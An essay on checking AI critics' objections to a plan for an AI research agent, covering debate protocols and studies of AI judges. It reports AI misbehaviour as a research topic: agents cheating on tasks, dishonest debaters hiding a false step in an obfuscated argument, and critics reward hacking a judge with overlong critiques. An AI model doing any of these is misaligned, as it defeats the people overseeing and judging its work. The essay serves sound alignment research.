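An AI critic can make several objections to a plan in one reply, and readers may have to check each of them in a different way. Imagine that a company wants an AI agent to do alignment research for a year. Its safety team defends the plan with four arguments:

1. The agent did not cheat on any of 300 test tasks, so it probably cheats on fewer than 1% of tasks. It is therefore unlikely to cheat on any of its 1,000 research tasks.
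2. An agent that does not cheat is honest, and an honest agent tells people about the flaws it notices in its work. So this agent will tell us about such flaws.
3. No rival will release a comparable system for 12 months, so we will have time to check the agent's results by hand.
4. The remaining chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, which is worth accepting in return for earlier medical treatments.

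The company asks an AI critic for objections and gets one to each argument.

| Objection | What would make it right | Who could check it | View that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate below 1% does not make cheating unlikely over 1,000 tasks | The premise can be true and the conclusion false | Anyone who can do the arithmetic | A critique can be right while the question stays open |
| "Honest" first means "does not cheat" and then "volunteers bad news" | The team needs both meanings and has evidence for only one | The team and any careful reader | Many disputes are about words |
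| Rivals caught up within five months of each of the company's last four releases | The evidence makes a 12-month lead unlikely | Forecasters now, and everyone in a year | Realism |
| Everyone would bear the risk, but mainly rich countries would get the treatments | This is unfair by the reader's own values, or by moral facts if there are any | Each reader, for her own values | The answers depend on values |

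The team can confirm the objection about cheating in one line. An agent that cheats on 0.5% of tasks is well within the team's limit, but if the tasks are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 1,000 is

$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 99.3\%$$

People can accept this whatever they think about ethics or free will, and they can redo the calculation instead of trusting the critic. The objection does not prove that the plan is unsafe. The team might show that a single case of cheating would do little harm. It could also run more tests, though it would need about 60,000 without any cheating to be as confident that the chance of cheating during the year is below 5%.

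The objection about honesty depends on what the team meant by "honest", which the critic may have misread. If the 300 tests also covered whether the agent reported its own mistakes, the objection fails. People who think most disputes are verbal should find this kind of critic especially useful, but they still have to ask whether any disagreement remains once the team stops using the word.

Readers can look up the release dates now and judge whether they support the objection about rivals. The company will have made its decision before the next 12 months show whether the team's forecast was wrong. There may well be a fact about when rivals will catch up, as a realist would say, but that does not help the company learn it in time. The critic's record on similar forecasts is a reasonable guide to this question. That record would be a much poorer guide to the chance of a disaster, since forecasters'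 accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk.

The critic can support the objection about fairness by pointing to something the reader already cares about, such as any promise the company has made to share the benefits of AI widely. If fairness is a matter of values, the critic cannot decide for the reader how much it should count. If there are moral facts, the critic may have discovered one, but readers would still need a way to tell the discovery from a confident mistake. So realists and their opponents both have a reason to leave this decision to people for now, although some realists hope that will change.

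### Finding a flaw and finding none

A critic can show readers where a plan's flaw is, but has nothing to show them when reporting that the plan has no flaw. Similarly, anyone can confirm that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying 83 by 97, but someone who looked for factors and found none can only describe the search.

How much an unsuccessful search is worth depends on how often the critic finds flaws that are there. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the plan has a serious flaw, and that the critic finds such flaws 60% of the time and never invents one. If it reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to

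$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 29\%$$

Five critics that miss flaws independently would lower the figure to 1%, but five that miss the same flaws would leave it at 29%. The company also has to find out how often its critic succeeds. It could plant flaws in other plans, as Dycke and Gurevych did with research papers, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those the planners looked for and missed.

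No proof checker can confirm that a whole plan is safe, but the company can check some narrower claims completely. If the critic says that the agent deleted no files during the 300 tests, somebody can check by reading all 300 records.

Readers can also find it hard to check a reported flaw. Claude Opus 4 described a worthless critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia as devastating, and a reader who took its word would have been worse off than one who never asked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that checking matters in practice. They had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and then criticise its own solutions, and asked a weaker model to judge whether each solution was correct. The critic helped in three of the five pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the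 judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to take its objections on trust.

Where the critic helped, the judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This fits the asymmetry, because a critic can refute a program with an input that makes it fail but has no equally short way to show that it always works. Rebuttals added nothing measurable to the first critique. Five pairings is a small sample, and all the problems had answers that a computer could check, so it is uncertain whether the same would hold for a safety plan.

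### Arguments too long to check

A critic may know that an argument contains a flaw and still be unable to find it. If the company's full safety case made 200 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was false, but a critic might have no idea which.

This is a serious problem for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge. In one version, a debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the opponent picks one to attack, and they repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to assess. This is meant to let a person judge work far too complex to check in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how a dishonest debater can defeat this method with an obfuscated argument, one divided up so that nobody can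 locate the false step.

One example is a huge number, the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one range does contain a factor, but it would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If the opponent picks a range at random, the debater divides that range into smaller ones.

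Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent gives probabilities instead of choosing a claim to attack. The debater must then say which probability is too high or too low. If one of 100 claims is false and neither side can tell which, the opponent can give each claim a 99% chance of being true while maintaining that one of them is false. The debater cannot reliably find an estimate that is far off, so the opponent wins without locating the flaw. However, an honest debater can lose with a correct argument if it is too sensitive to many uncertain claims.

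*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposed simpler rules. After the debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, her opponent, Bob, can either object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick one of the smaller claims to continue with. Suppose the judge will accept a statistical assumption if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the majority does not in fact support it, at least a quarter of the papers on her list must be wrong or misdescribed, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one by picking at random. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single bad paper would overturn her claim. Bob might have to read all 50 to find it, so the rules let him win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive.

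Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false and Bob picks in the best way, his chance of choosing a false claim is at least 1/ρ. When two thirds of the papers support Alice, ρ is 4. For a chain of 20 steps that must all be true, it is 20. If the debate goes through d levels, Bob's chance of ending at a false claim is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}$$

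With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates would give Bob a 99% chance of catching a false conclusion. If each claim split into 99, checking everything could mean reading almost a million claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do substantially better if they use people's judgements but nothing about how people reach them.

These results are mathematics, so critics can be right about them in a straightforward way. An early version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues had an error in its main theorem, which three of them found and corrected.

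But the theorems assume that the judge will answer the smallest questions correctly. That assumption is reasonable if the last question is whether a particular paper supports a claim. If the last question is whether a 1-in-10,000 risk is fair, the debaters have only reduced a long disagreement to a short one. The argument against presentism is short enough to check, but philosophers still disagree about it because some reject one of its premises.

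Judges also make mistakes about matters of fact. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true statement about a little-known technology, such as supersonic airliners, and another copy argue for a false one. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. A single AI adviser arguing for one side did not improve their accuracy. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though chance might explain the fall.

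Debate seems to help people, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing how a debater presented its case moved human judges about 9 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong.

### Training a critic to please a judge

Such biases do more damage if a company uses the judge's ratings to train the critic. The critic writes many objections, the judge (a person or another model) rates them, and training makes the critic more likely to write the kinds of objections that got high ratings. If the judge overrates some bad objections, the critic will learn to write those too, because the training cannot distinguish a deserved rating from a mistaken one.

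Such mistakes can matter even if the judge rarely makes them. In one test, before training, the small model Qwen rated 29% of the nearly worthless AI-written critiques at 0.9 or higher. At that rate, a critic that wrote ten worthless objections would have a 97% chance of getting at least one such rating. After training on expert ratings, Qwen made this mistake on none of the 58 AI-written critiques. But a judge that makes it 5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 58 critiques without a mistake, and a critic in training may write thousands of objections. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests training models against such judges as the natural next step, and predicts that reward hacking, in which a model exploits a judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better, will be a major challenge.

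Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) saw this happen in mathematics, where they knew the right answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model to solve problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Eventually its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising.

Adding a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, kept accuracy from falling for much longer and raised its peak from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

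At first, however, the critic exploited the judge as well, by writing longer and longer critiques. The judge was biased towards length, so the critic soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from making a subtle point clearly.

Kenton and colleagues could see that something had gone wrong because they could compare the ratings with the correct answers. A company that trained a critic on philosophical or strategic questions might see only the rising ratings and mistake them for progress. It could have experts check a sample of highly rated objections, but then the critic might learn to exploit the experts' biases.

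On the view that answers depend on values, it can be unclear whether a judge has overrated an objection. Few people would defend preferring an objection because it is long. But a judge who consistently prefers objections that appeal to simplicity may be biased, or may hold a cognitive value that she would stand by on reflection. In either case, a critic trained on her ratings will learn to appeal to simplicity.

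### When several models agree

A company might try to protect itself by consulting several models and trusting an objection, or the lack of one, only if they agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain how much this can achieve. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is c, the chance that both accept it is

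$$p_1p_2 + c\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time will both be wrong 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 8.8% of the time if the correlation is 0.3.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models with publicly available weights. In one comparison, they read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A company would often do better to choose more accurate models than more varied ones.

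They also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges gave only about two votes' worth of independent information. If every pair of n judges has errors with the same correlation c, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent votes. For nine judges to be worth two, c would have to be about 0.44. Adding more judges would hardly help, since with that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3 votes.

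Better models will not necessarily solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one set of test questions and 60% on another. More accurate models were more likely to share their errors. Agreement is still useful when models tend to make different mistakes, because the wrong answers scatter and the right one gets the most votes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses this to pick out reliable answers, but notes that no measure of agreement can detect when every model gives the same wrong answer.

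We can detect some shared errors even when nobody knows the truth. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is more. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. One could do the same with "a fully determined choice can be free" and "no fully determined choice can be free", as long as "free" means the same in both. But two models that consistently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one will pass the test.

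On questions without a correct answer, agreement between models may reflect only similar training. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) had models and people choose the important sentences in a text, and found that the models agreed with one another several times more than with the people. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) surveyed eight models from six companies on 119 positions about matters such as human nature and justice. The models agreed on about half of the positions, including that the social and political order is unjust. Lopez-Sola and colleagues do not treat the eight models as independent, because the models share training data and methods.

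If five models all told the company that the risk was unfair, a realist about ethics should ask how independent the models' errors are before counting their agreement as five pieces of evidence. Someone who thinks fairness depends on people's values should ask whether the people who would bear the risk agree, since the models may share an outlook that many of those people reject.

### Whether anyone could check an AI philosopher

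Some writers hope that AI systems will eventually be good enough at philosophy for people to rely on their answers as well as their criticisms. The difficulty is knowing when they are good enough.

Wei Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, doubts that anyone knows how to check whether an AI is doing philosophy well. AI image generators then often drew hands with four or six fingers. Dai thought developers would eventually solve this, because anyone can recognise a bad hand, people understand how hands work, and developers can take more photographs for training. Good philosophy is also scarce in the training data, but people cannot quickly produce more of it, lack a good explicit account of how it works, and cannot easily tell whether a model is getting better at it. Dai later noted that AI-generated hands had improved a lot.

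One reader asked why models could not learn philosophy from the existing literature and people's ratings, and thought people would not hand power to systems they knew to be incompetent. Dai replied that technology might advance faster than the wisdom to handle it, that people might lock in their present values, and that AI systems trained to persuade might manipulate people with bad philosophical arguments. Dai was unsure about much of this, but thought the uncertainty itself meant the risk could be large.

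Dai's worry is partly about whether people can recognise good philosophy at all, so high ratings from today's experts would not answer it. Progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it works, would be better evidence because it might give people a standard to check against.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a personal guest post published by the research organisation Forethought. The post puts the chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%. Even if such systems fell short of that, the blogger thinks they would probably get closer than humans. One argument is that people already know many things they cannot verify, such as that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. Another is that evolution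 did not select people for philosophical knowledge, so developers who aim for it directly should be able to do better.

Bentham's Bulldog describes two main ways to get there. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning rather than on whether their conclusions are agreeable. The best of these systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, which Dai doubts. Errors could also build up. If each round had a 10% chance of promoting systems that only sounded wise to their examiners, the chance of this happening at least once in ten rounds would be 65%.

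The other proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test which systems do best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and scientific problems, and then ask those systems about philosophy. But two ways of reasoning might do equally well in science and disagree about ethics. One system might accept the repugnant conclusion and another reject it, and no forecasting test would show which was right. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may differ between the two kinds of question, but finds it hard to see how people could be assured of the right answers if this plan failed.

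Bentham's Bulldog thinks the best evidence would be systems built in very different ways giving the same answers. Agreement would be impressive if their errors were independent, but systems that learned from the same human writing might also share its mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is optimistic enough to argue, in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, that people should leave most high-stakes decisions to such AIs once they are aligned, coherent and well tested.

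*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, gives a different reason for optimism. Williamson thinks that philosophy is a science whose methods are not starkly different from those of other sciences, and that thousands of researchers advance it in small steps. If so, AI systems that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once. On this view, an AI system's success in other sciences is evidence that it can do philosophy.

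The success of AI systems in mathematics may not support this, because a computer can check a proof and nothing similar exists for philosophy. According to one reply to the post, logic and set theory give a formal account of mathematics, and science has an imperfect one, but philosophy has nothing like them. If philosophy is just another science, its practitioners need to explain why they understand their own methods so much less well than other scientists understand theirs. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, but is not confident.

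Carlsmith's worry would remain even if AI systems became excellent at philosophy, because they might extend people's concepts in ways that people would not endorse on reflection. The relevant evidence would be what people accept after careful thought, provided the systems had not manipulated them into accepting it. Success in science or agreement among AI systems would not settle whether people would endorse the extensions.

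Suppose a future model gives the company an argument that the unequal risk is unjust, and the company's philosophers can't find a flaw in it. Dai could say that the philosophers may not know how to spot what is wrong with it. Bentham's Bulldog would want to know whether models that reason differently agree, and someone who accepts Williamson's view could look at how well the model does in other sciences. Carlsmith would ask whether the people concerned would accept the model's idea of justice if they thought it through.
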